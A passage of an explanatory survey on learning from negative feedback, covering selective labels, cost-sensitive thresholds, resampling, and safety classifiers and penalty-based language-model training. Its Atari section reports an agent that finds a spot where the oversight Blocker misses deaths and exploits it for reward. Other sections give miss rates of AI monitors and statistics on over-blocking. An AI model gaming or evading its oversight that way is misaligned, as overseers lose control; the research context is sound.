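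Kakade and colleagues tested the Banditron on 673,768 Reuters news articles in four categories. Even with the value of γ that worked best (0.05), its error rate was 16.3%, compared with 5.3% for a Perceptron that was given the true labels. Without random guesses, the Banditron's top-scoring class would still have been wrong about 13% of the time, so most of the extra errors came from learning less. The gap was smaller on synthetic data with nine classes and 5% wrong labels, where the Banditron's error rate was 13% and the Perceptron's was 10%.

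When labels are noisy, the bound on the Banditron's excess mistakes grows as T to the power of two-thirds. A later algorithm, *Newtron*, reduced that growth to the square root of T for one family of logarithmic losses.

A learner can avoid random guessing if it has a finite list of candidate rules and one of them is perfect. It guesses the class that the largest number of rules predict. If told "wrong", it deletes all of those rules, which make up at least 1/k of the remaining list when there are k classes. With 1,000 rules and ten classes, Kakade and colleagues' bound is 69 mistakes. With full feedback, the learner would make at most 9, because each mistake would eliminate at least half the remaining rules. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) proves that, for any set of rules, the best mistake bound with bandit feedback is at most about k times the best one with full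 feedback.

Importance weighting is the same correction as dividing users' reports by their propensities, but here the probabilities are known exactly because the system sets them. Raman and colleagues use it for apple tasting with noisy labels. The weighting works only if every option has some chance of being tried. A filter that never delivers a certain kind of message gets no labels for that kind, and no weight can make up for the missing labels.

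### When rejected cases can't be tried

In courts and lending, past decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. Researchers call this the *selective-labels problem*. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long studied a closely related problem, *verification bias*, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test. A court can't fill in the missing outcomes by releasing a random 2% of the defendants it considers dangerous. Lenders can experiment more easily, but each experiment risks leaving someone with a debt they can't repay.

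*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how badly retraining on accepted cases can go. In lending terms, its example has two groups of applicants, one with 90% of the people and one with 10%, and everybody in both groups repays. The model has a single weight, and increasing it raises the small group's score and lowers the large group's by the same amount. With the weight at zero, the model treats the groups equally and accepts everyone, which is the best it can do. But if the weight starts even slightly above zero, the lender accepts only the small group. All of them repay, so retraining increases the weight as far as it will go. The model then gives 90% of applicants the highest probability of default it can, even though nobody in its training data defaulted.

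Bail data have a further trap, because detained defendants do have a recorded outcome. They nearly always appear in court, since they are in custody. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, used 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania to compare five ways of handling such defendants when training a model to predict who will fail to appear:

| What the developer does with detained defendants | What this assumes |
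|---|---|
| Keeps the recorded outcome, usually "appeared" | They would have appeared if released |
| Labels them all "failed to appear" | None would have appeared |
| Leaves them out | They are a random sample of all defendants |
| Leaves them out and weights each released defendant by 1 / probability of release | Everyone had some chance of release, and the data include everything that affected the decision |
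| Fills in their outcomes from the 52 most similar released defendants | Similar records mean similar behaviour |

Nobody can check these assumptions against the data. Testing the models on released defendants doesn't show which assumptions are right either, because all the combinations of method and model scored between 9.8 and 11.5 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. Yet the risks they predicted varied considerably, sometimes more between methods than between types of model.

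Differences between judges provide some evidence. Suppose two judges each get 100 similar defendants, and one releases 90 while the other releases 60. A developer can take the 90 people the lenient judge released, let a model choose 30 of them to detain, and count how many of the remaining 60 failed to appear. The developer can then compare that count with the number who failed to appear among the 60 people the strict judge released. This tests the model against a human at the same release rate, without guessing any outcomes. Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced this kind of comparison. It works only if the judges get similar cases, and it provides no information about the ten people the lenient judge detained.

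Another option is to ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients whose treatment made it impossible to see whether they would have recovered. It evaluates models separately on the known outcomes and on the experts' guesses, because the guesses may be wrong.

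A developer can calculate a range instead of guessing the missing outcomes. If a court releases 60 of 100 defendants and 12 of those 60 fail to appear, the failure rate if everyone were released would be between 12% and 52%, depending on the other 40. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives bounds for assessing whether an algorithm could improve on human decisions when the judge knew things that the data don't record. Its exact answers require stronger assumptions, including that the recorded data account for which outcomes are missing.

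Valdrighi and colleagues train on such ranges. They use the ordinary loss for accepted applicants. For each rejected applicant, they assume only that the probability of repayment lies between two limits, and they use a loss at least as high as the expected loss for any probability in that range. This limits how far each retrained model can be from the one that full labels would have produced, and that maximum distance shrinks as the range narrows or the lender accepts more people. In lending experiments, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every label. It needs outside knowledge to set useful limits, because without it the range for a rejected applicant runs from 0% to 100%.

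## How should the unequal costs of errors enter training?

The methods described so far mostly give misses and false alarms equal weight. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) worked out how a classifier should make decisions when one of these errors is worse than the other.

Let p be the probability that an output is bad. Passing the output has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and marking it as bad has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false alarm. Marking it is cheaper when

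p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false alarm

which rearranges to

p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

If the costs are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01, so the classifier should block an output even when it is 98% likely to be fine. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so the developer can measure both in pounds or both in minutes.

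The threshold can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one. If it approves a payment, it earns 2% of the amount when the payment is honest and loses the whole amount when it is fraudulent. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above 40%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%.

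Elkan warns that a developer must measure all costs from the same starting point. Suppose a good loan earns a bank 1 and a bad loan loses it 5. The bank should refuse an applicant whose chance of default is above 1/6, or 17%. If it counts the profit on a good loan twice, as a gain from approving and again as a loss from refusing, the threshold rises to 2/7, or 29%.

Negative feedback rarely includes these costs, so someone has to estimate them separately. Sparse flags also make a low threshold hard to apply. In the earlier flagging example, a response with a 1% chance of being bad has a 0.119% chance of being flagged, barely more than the 0.1% for a response that is certainly good.

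### When bad outputs are rare

Accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, is a poor target when bad outputs are rare. Suppose an assistant takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm:

| Classifier | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 10 | 0 | 99.90% | 990 |
| Catches nine of the ten | 1 | 50 | 99.49% | 149 |

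Even on real data, a useless classifier that always predicts the more common class can be more accurate than a trained one. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) cites a mammography dataset on which a decision tree reached about 97% accuracy, while the useless classifier would have reached 97.68%. Elkan describes how C4.5, a standard program for building decision trees, often simplifies a tree until it assigns every example to the common class.

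The simplest remedy is to train the classifier on the data as they are and account for the costs afterwards, by applying the cost-based threshold to its probabilities. Elkan recommends this approach for the standard methods he examined. It requires good *calibration*, meaning, for example, that about 1% of the outputs to which the classifier gives a 1% probability of being bad are in fact bad.

### Changing the training data

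Many developers change the training data instead. Elkan proved that a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 will behave as if its threshold were t if the developer multiplies the number of good examples by

t / (1 − t)

For a threshold of 0.01, that is 1/99. The developer can delete 98 of every 99 good examples (*undersampling*), include each bad example 99 times (*oversampling*), or give each bad example 99 times the weight in the loss. KTO, a method for training language models on good-or-bad verdicts, also has separate weights for good and bad examples.

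A popular form of oversampling called SMOTE invents new examples of the rare class. It picks a real example and one of its nearest neighbours from the same class, then places a new example at a random point on the line between them:

new example = first + λ × (second − first), with λ between 0 and 1

If one patient is 60 with a blood pressure of 140, another is 70 with a blood pressure of 160, and λ is 0.3, the invented patient is 63 with a blood pressure of 146.

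All of these methods distort the predicted probabilities. If bad outputs make up 0.1% of the real data, the odds of an output being bad are 1 to 999. If the developer resamples until they make up 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, which is 111 times as high. A classifier trained on the new mixture inflates the odds for every output by the same factor:

| Real probability of being bad | Predicted probability after resampling |
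|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 53% |
| 10% | 92% |

Applying the threshold of 0.01 to these predictions would block any output with more than about a 0.009% chance of being bad. That would make sense only if a miss cost about 11,000 times as much as a false alarm, instead of 99 times. The developer must first divide the predicted odds by 111. In general, if b is the real share of bad outputs and b′ is their share after resampling,

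real odds = predicted odds × [b / (1 − b)] / [b′ / (1 − b′)]

This correction assumes that resampling changes only how many good and bad examples there are, not what either kind looks like. Random deletion and copying satisfy this on average, but SMOTE doesn't because it invents new examples, so the correction is then only approximate.

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested whether resampling improves predictions on ten medical datasets covering 605,842 patients. They made the classes equal in size by deletion, copying or SMOTE. None of the three methods made the models better at ranking patients by risk. The probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, which is the usual measure of ranking, fell by 0.002 to 0.01.

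Calibration got much worse. The *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.029 to 0.080. For comparison, if 4% of people have a condition, predicting a 4% risk for everyone gives a score of 0.038. Andersen and colleagues also cite simulations in which standard recalibration didn't fully correct the problem.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) is more favorable to SMOTE. In tests of two types of tree-based model on five datasets, SMOTE harmed calibration only slightly and usually improved ranking enough to justify the harm. Random deletion was much more damaging, especially when the rare class was very rare, because few examples remained. However, Intharah and colleagues report that independent studies find smaller gains from SMOTE-type methods when the model is strong and the developer tunes the threshold. They also estimate that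 in 37% of applications, developers resample the data before setting aside a test set. Copies or blends of test examples can then end up in the training data and make the results look too good.

Reweighting is better justified when a model is too simple to predict every probability well, because the weights make training prioritise reducing the most harmful errors. Otherwise, the evidence favours training on the original data and moving the decision threshold.

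### Limiting one kind of error

To set a cost-based threshold, somebody has to assign a cost to each kind of error. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, call this "sometimes difficult or immoral", as when the error is failing to diagnose a severe disease. One workaround they describe sets the cost ratio equal to the ratio of the class sizes. If 0.1% of outputs are bad, a miss then counts 999 times as much as a false alarm. The threshold becomes 0.1%, so the classifier blocks every output that is likelier than average to be bad. However, the rarity of a fault is a poor guide to how much harm it does.

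In *Neyman-Pearson classification*, the developer chooses a maximum rate for the more serious error, say 5% for misses, and then makes the other error as rare as possible. This avoids having to set costs. Picking the threshold at which the classifier misses 5% of the bad examples in the data doesn't reliably enforce the limit. When Tong, Feng and Li (2016) did this on 1,000 simulated datasets in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, the true error rate exceeded the limit about half the time, as expected, since the rate in a sample is as likely to be too low as too high.

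Their solution leaves a safety margin. The developer sets aside n bad examples, trains the classifier on the rest of the data, and chooses a threshold at which it misses only m of those n. The number m must be small enough that a classifier with a true miss rate of 5% would have at most a 5% chance of doing so well. For a maximum miss rate a, the condition is

P(m or fewer misses) = sum over j from 0 to m of [n! / (j!(n − j)!)] × a^j × (1 − a)^(n − j) ≤ 0.05

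Suppose we want 95% confidence that a classifier misses at most 5% of bad examples. If we check it on 100 bad examples, it can miss only one. If we check it on 1,000, it can miss 38. With fewer than 59, even catching every bad example isn't enough evidence.

A strict limit on one error can make the other very common. Tong and colleagues applied such a limit to forecasts of state-led mass killings, using 6,365 records of which only 60 preceded a killing. To keep the false alarm rate to 40%, they suggested allowing up to 20% of killings to be missed, a limit that held with only 90% confidence. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) describes a classifier that controls both error rates by leaving some cases for someone else to decide.

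Companies that filter chatbot traffic often limit false alarms instead, to avoid blocking ordinary users. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) compared two filters at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A small classifier caught 44.8% of harmful content, while a larger model that reasoned before answering caught 10.1%.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to train game-playing agents without a single serious mistake. They defined one catastrophe in each of three Atari games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. A person could prevent all of these by stepping in at the last moment.

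For about 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched a slowed-down game frame by frame. When the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher replaced its action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The researcher's decisions to block or allow each action were then used as labels to train a classifier, the Blocker, which took over for the next 12 to 24 hours with the game at full speed.

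The researchers trained the Blocker with the ordinary loss, then set its threshold low to try to avoid any misses. But if the threshold is too low, the Blocker stops so many actions that the agent can't learn the game, so they suggest starting very low and raising the threshold until it can.

With oversight, the agents caused no catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, oversight reduced deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

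Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that were penalized for catastrophes but could cause them once the human had stopped blocking. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but the rate never seemed to reach zero. In Pong, the problem was forgetting rather than the size of the penalty, which was larger than anything the agent could win. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The Blocker still stops the action when the policy has forgotten the penalty.

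An early version of the Blocker failed in Road Runner. Dying at the right moment let the agent repeat the first level, where points were easier to get. After 16 million frames, the agent found a spot in the top right corner of the screen where the Blocker didn't recognise that the agent was about to die. The death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. A miss rate measured on old data is therefore a poor guide to how often the Blocker will miss when the agent benefits from misses and keeps trying new actions.

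The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and trained the Blocker again. This cut the death rate by a factor of 20, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

They also estimated how much human work the method needs:

time = seconds per label × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The time is short because a new agent attempts catastrophes often. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, it attempted one only about every 100,000 frames, and collecting the same 120 examples from it would take 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, a harder game with many rooms, supervising an agent until it had reached all the ledges it could fall from would take at least a year. So the better an agent behaves, the longer it takes to collect the bad examples that a Blocker needs.

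### Showing that misses are rare

Testing a classifier also requires bad examples. If its true miss rate is a, the chance that it catches all of n independent bad examples is (1 − a)^n. To rule out a miss rate of a or more with 95% confidence, the developer needs a perfect record on enough examples to make this chance at most 5%:

(1 − a)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − a), or roughly 3/a

Catching all of 300 bad examples shows only that the miss rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 bad examples with no misses, or about 4,700 with one miss.

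If one output in 10,000 is bad, a developer would have to check about 30 million random outputs to find 3,000 bad ones. At 0.8 seconds each, the speed of the Pong labelling, this would take about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. Checking only the outputs that the classifier flags would be quicker but wouldn't reveal the bad outputs it misses.

Published tests are usually far smaller. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes a safety filter that missed 6 of 369 rule violations and blocked 1 of 238 harmless requests, rates of 1.6% and 0.4%. These counts show with 95% confidence only that the true rates are below about 3.2% and 2%.

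Developers can also write bad examples themselves or generate them with a model. This makes it practical to get 3,000 examples, but the result then applies to invented faults, which may be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

### The cost of false alarms

Aiming only for a low miss rate leads to systems that block too much. Another filter in the *COGNIT-Guard* tests blocked 85 of the same 238 harmless requests, and each such error in a chatbot is a needless refusal for the user.

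On social media, a false alarm is a wrongly removed post. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that about one in ten removals on Facebook and Instagram was a mistake. These mistakes affected less than 0.1% of all posts, which is close to the false-alarm rate because nearly all posts are acceptable. But people post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct by mid-2026.

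In these summaries, Meta reports *prevalence*, an estimate of the share of views that are of rule-breaking content, which was 0.07% to 0.08% for nudity and sexual activity on Facebook. It doesn't report a miss rate, and calculating one from prevalence would also require knowing how much rule-breaking content Meta had caught.

People whose posts are removed can often complain, unlike users whose spam filter discards a good message without telling them. Platforms in the EU reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The error rate among all decisions is probably lower, because people are more likely to appeal when they think the platform was wrong.

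Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the false-positive and false-negative rates of a safety classifier in a working product. Claude Code is a programming assistant that can run commands on a user's computer, and the classifier decides whether to block commands that look risky. A quick filter first checks each command and errs towards blocking. If it flags a command, a slower check reasons about the command and makes the final decision.

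| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overreaching actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 52 real examples are commands that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few examples, the true miss rate for both checks could be from about 9% to 30%.

If 10 of every 10,000 commands are dangerous, the slower check prevents about 809 false alarms and causes about one extra miss, so it is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one command in 10,000 is dangerous, that threshold rises to about 7,800 times.

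A developer can also make each false alarm less disruptive. When the classifier blocks a command, Claude Code normally looks for a safer way to continue, and it involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If every block ended the session instead, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would stop about a third of harmless tasks that need 100 checked commands.

Frequent interruptions can also cause misses, because people stop reading the warnings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. It also describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. The testers blocked it in 13.6% of cases, while a later version of the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5%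 after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users.

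## Why is it hard to train a language model away from bad outputs?

A classifier can block bad outputs, but to make the model write fewer of them, a developer has to lower their probability. This raises the probability of other outputs, and the softmax largely determines which ones.

Suppose a model is completing "Wash the wool jumper in … water". It gives "hot" a probability of 0.60, "cool" 0.30, "cold" 0.09 and "boiling" 0.01. An annotator has marked an answer containing "boiling" as bad, so the developer trains the model to reduce ln p(boiling), the logarithm of that word's probability. A gradient step of size one changes the scores like this:

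- The rejected word's score falls by one minus its probability, here 0.99.
- Every other word's score rises by its own probability, so "hot" gains 0.60, "cool" 0.30 and "cold" 0.09.

The table shows the resulting probabilities, along with what would have happened if the annotator had rejected "hot" instead.

| Next word | Before | After rejecting "boiling" | After rejecting "hot" |
|---|---|---|---|
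| hot | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| cool | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| cold | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| boiling | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Rejecting "boiling" raised the probability of "hot" by 0.08, although "boiling" had a probability of only 0.01. The rest of the increase came from "cool" and "cold", the two words that wouldn't ruin the jumper. The softmax divides everything by 1.60 to make the new probabilities add up to one, so a word's probability increases only if its score rose by more than ln 1.60, or 0.47. Only the score for "hot" rose that much. After five such steps, "hot" has a probability of 0.97.

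Rejecting "hot" works much better. "Cool" becomes as likely as "hot", and "cold" becomes more likely too. A negative gradient therefore tends to spread probability across other outputs when it is applied to the model's most likely output, and to concentrate probability on the most likely output when it is applied to an unlikely one.

Training against a bad output has no natural stopping point. Training toward a good output minimises −ln p, where p is the output's probability. This loss reaches zero when p is 1, and the push on the output's score fades as p approaches 1. Training against a bad output reverses the sign, so the loss has no minimum and the push gets stronger as the output gets rarer. Each tenfold cut in the output's probability lowers the loss by 2.3, even from one in a million to one in ten million. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that ordinary gradient descent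 has convergence guarantees, while many methods that train on bad outputs simply flip the sign.

### Losses that limit the push

Between 2019 and 2024, researchers developed several losses that weaken the negative gradient as training proceeds. The oldest is *unlikelihood training*, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019, partly to stop models from repeating themselves. For each unwanted token it minimises

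−ln(1 − p)

which is also the loss Chou and colleagues used for rejected class labels. It lowers the token's score by p instead of 1 − p. In the example, it would lower the score of "boiling" by only 0.01, but would lower "hot" by 0.60 if that were the rejected word. So it mainly penalises mistakes the model is likely to make.

The later methods work on whole answers and compare the model with a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy from before this stage of training. Let R be the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and let σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

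*Direct Preference Optimization*, or DPO (2023), trains on pairs of answers to the same question, one better and one worse. Its loss is

−ln σ(M), where M = β·ln R(better) − β·ln R(worse)

and β is a setting that developers often put at about 0.1. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, show that the push on both answers is proportional to β × [1 − σ(M)], so it weakens as the pair moves apart.

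KTO (2024), the method with separate weights for good and bad examples, doesn't need pairs. Its losses on single answers are

good: w(good) × σ(β·z − β·ln R)

bad: w(bad) × σ(β·ln R − β·z)

Here z estimates how far the model as a whole has drifted from the reference. The loss on a bad answer always lies between zero and w(bad), so suppressing that answer can reduce the loss by at most w(bad).

NPO, or *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), uses bad examples only. Its developers wanted models to unlearn particular texts without losing their other abilities. The loss is

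(2/β) × ln(1 + R^β)

which approaches zero as the bad answer disappears.

These limits take effect slowly. Suppose a bad answer is 100 tokens long, β is 0.1, z is zero and the probability of the better answer in DPO's pair hasn't changed. The table shows how much of the original push remains as the bad answer becomes less likely.

| Method | Each token 7% less likely | Each token 39% less likely |
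|---|---|---|
| Minimising ln p | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 67% | 1.3% |
| KTO | 89% | 2.7% |
| NPO | 67% | 1.3% |

In the middle column, the whole answer is a thousand times less likely than it was, but most of the push remains. By the last column, the push is nearly gone.

DPO, KTO and NPO also share a weakness that unlikelihood training avoids. They measure how far an answer's probability has fallen since training began, not how likely the answer was at the start. If the reference model would almost never give an answer, training still pushes it down at full strength at first, as it did with "boiling". *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studied models that handle images and text, found that DPO's limit is often too weak for such easy cases.

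### When good answers lose probability too

DPO's loss depends only on how likely the better answer is relative to the worse one. If the better answer becomes half as likely and the worse one becomes a hundred times less likely, the loss still improves. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this fall in the better answer's probability *likelihood displacement*. It is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good answers, but that probability can also go to answers with the opposite meaning.

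They demonstrated this with one-word answers to questions about whether the model agreed with a statement. They first trained the models in the ordinary way to give the preferred word, then used DPO on a single question, with that word as the better answer. When the small model OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but harmless variants such as lower-case "yes" gained the lost probability.

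"Yes" can gain because of how a language model computes its scores. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers and each possible next word as another list, and a word's score is high when the two lists point the same way. Training the model to prefer one word to another shifts the first list towards the better word and away from the worse one. As a toy version, put the words on a single scale of agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. The direction from "Never" to "No" is then

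−1 − (−2) = +1

which is also the direction of "Yes". One unit of movement adds 1 to the score of "Yes" and takes 1 from "No" and 2 from "Never". If the probabilities were 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10, they become 0.29, 0.68 and 0.03. "No" is now 23 times as likely as "Never" instead of 8.5 times, so DPO's loss has improved, but the model is about six times as likely to say "Yes".

The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues tried to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, they had the model generate two answers, and a second language model judged whether each was a refusal. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties. After DPO, the refusal rate of Gemma-2B fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and that of Llama-3-8B from 74.4% to 33.4%. The training was aimed only at refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the fall. In over 70% of the pairs, both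 answers were refusals and so were similar, like "No" and "Never".

Razin and colleagues used their theory to predict which pairs would do this. Let G be the sum of the model's internal lists over all the tokens of the better answer, and B the same sum for the worse one. Their score is

G·B − G·G

where the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A high score means that the worse answer resembles the better one from the model's point of view. In tests on general preference data, the better answers lost more probability the higher the score, while counting differences in wording predicted almost nothing. Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but with more than that the rates fell again. Adding an ordinary loss on the better answers also prevented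 the fall, though it raised refusal rates by less.

Ren and Sutherland studied where the lost probability goes in longer answers. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with DPO on 5,000 pairs and tracked several kinds of answer, including the better answer, the worse one and rephrased versions of each. All became less likely except the continuation formed by taking the model's most probable token at each position. The average log-probability of that continuation rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Ordinary training on the better answers had raised their log-probability only from −130 to −90.

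Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. What happened in the "boiling" example happens at every token. The worse answers in such datasets often come from people or other models, so the model being trained would rarely have written them. Penalising them moves probability to whatever the model already favoured, which may be a repetitive phrase instead of a good answer.

As a remedy, they trained the model to imitate both the better and the worse answers before DPO, so that the worse ones were no longer unlikely when the penalties began. ChatGPT and Claude compared the resulting model's answers with those of a model trained in the usual way. Before DPO, the new model won 47% of comparisons according to both judges. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude, although both figures fell after six passes. Displacement is still a problem, and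 *SquaredPO*, by Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, proposes further versions of DPO designed to resist it.

### Correct steps inside wrong answers

Displacement also occurs in reinforcement learning, where the model keeps generating new answers and learns from their rewards. A popular algorithm called GRPO has the model answer each question several times and scores each attempt relative to the others:

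advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, each right attempt gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The algorithm applies an attempt's score to every token in it, so in a wrong attempt it also penalizes tokens that had nothing to do with the mistake.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, found that this can ruin the training of models that answer questions with a search engine. In one run, the probability of correct answers stayed flat at first, then declined from about step 60 to step 120 while rewards were still rising. It then dropped sharply, and training collapsed. They also tested the model at various stages by applying a single update for one question at a time and measuring how it changed the probability of correct answers to that question.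 Late in training, the update made correct answers less likely for more than half of the questions.

Right and wrong attempts often began the same way. By training step 140, about 60% of wrong attempts opened with a search that found the same documents as a correct attempt. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so if every right attempt and 60% of the wrong ones share an opening search, 60% of the credit for that search cancels out. This alone would only slow learning, but wrong attempts with low probability under the model produce larger updates, and when their internal representations resemble those of the right attempts, their penalties can outweigh the rewards. The falling probabilities then make later penalties even larger.

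Deng and colleagues added a term to the loss that applies only when an action in the answer has become less likely, and only to the tokens responsible. Average results on seven question-answering tests were 37% to 45% better, in relative terms, than with ordinary GRPO. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the added term, because ordinary GRPO was prone to collapse.

### Training on wrong answers alone

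In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on mathematics using only its mistakes. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, attempted each of 7,500 problems eight times per round, and an automatic check marked each attempt right or wrong. The training discarded the right attempts and penalised every token in the wrong ones. The table compares this method with training only on right attempts and with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses both.

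| Training | Test problems solved at the first attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Right and wrong attempts (PPO) | 76.6% | 96.3% |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Right attempts only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Both, with rewards for right attempts cut to a tenth | 76.6% | 96.7% |

Training only with penalties for wrong answers raised the model's first-attempt score by 12.5 points, compared with 13.4 for PPO. It also preserved the variety of the model's answers, whereas training only with rewards for right answers made the model repeat a narrow set of solutions, so extra attempts helped less. On another model, Qwen3-4B, penalties alone did as well as GRPO, while rewards alone brought no improvement.

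The jumper example shows why this can work. Suppose the model completes the sentence 100 times and writes "hot" 60 times, "cool" 30 times, "cold" 9 times and "boiling" once. A checker marks "hot" and "boiling" as wrong, and training penalises only those 61 attempts. Averaged over all 100 attempts, a step of size one lowers the probability of "hot" from 0.60 to 0.51, raises "cool" from 0.30 to 0.38 and "cold" from 0.09 to 0.10, and leaves "boiling" at about 0.01. Both good words become more likely without any direct reward. The model mostly makes the mistakes that were already likely, so most penalties fall on "hot", and the rare penalty for "boiling" has little effect on the average.

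PPO, GRPO and Zhu's penalty-only method also limit each round of updates through *clipping*. With Zhu's setting, the penalty on a token stops once its probability is 20% lower than when the model wrote it. The limit resets when the model generates new answers, so the probability can still fall over many rounds, but more slowly. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy dropped noticeably after hundreds of steps of training with penalties alone. Their best recipe avoided this by keeping a tenth of the usual reward for right attempts.

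Other experiments support the finding about variety. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO with and without the negative gradients. Without them, the model's uncertainty about the next token collapsed, and it tried fewer distinct solutions. They also proved, for a simplified model, that penalising a wrong output increases this uncertainty when that output is the most likely one. This is consistent with the jumper example, where rejecting "hot" raises the uncertainty about the next word from 1.34 bits to 1.46, while rejecting "boiling" lowers it to 1.14.

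Setlur and colleagues found that penalising wrong answers has a second benefit. A wrong answer ends with a token that marks the end of the text, so penalising the answer also makes that token less likely. The model then tends to continue, often by checking its work and trying again. This helped in a number puzzle where the model could check a solution more easily than find one. It helped far less in multiplying long numbers, because the model was poor at checking its own answers.

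When training uses both rewards and penalties, the penalties may mostly determine the direction of the update. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) compared the direction of the overall update with the directions of the parts that came from right and wrong answers, and found that it matched the part from wrong answers much better. This doesn't show that the direction was good, since penalties could also dominate a run that was about to collapse.

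### When do penalties work?

One way to reconcile these findings is that penalties work if the model already gives good answers a fair probability and the verdicts are reliable. Zhu's experiment met both conditions: the model solved 63% of the problems before training, and a checker could verify each answer. The first condition matters because penalising one output raises the others according to how likely they already are. If "cool" had started at one in a million, penalising "hot" would mainly have made "cold" and "boiling" more likely. In this sense, penalties can only bring out abilities the model already has.

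The failures are harder to explain this way. In Razin's refusal experiment, the models already refused most unsafe requests, and the answers came from the models themselves, yet training still made them less safe. The cause is probably the labels, which can rank two answers correctly without showing whether either is good. When both answers were good refusals, one was still labelled as worse, so DPO penalised thousands of tokens of good refusals. One answer was also labelled as better when both were bad, and Razin and colleagues found that pairs without any refusal lowered refusal rates as well.

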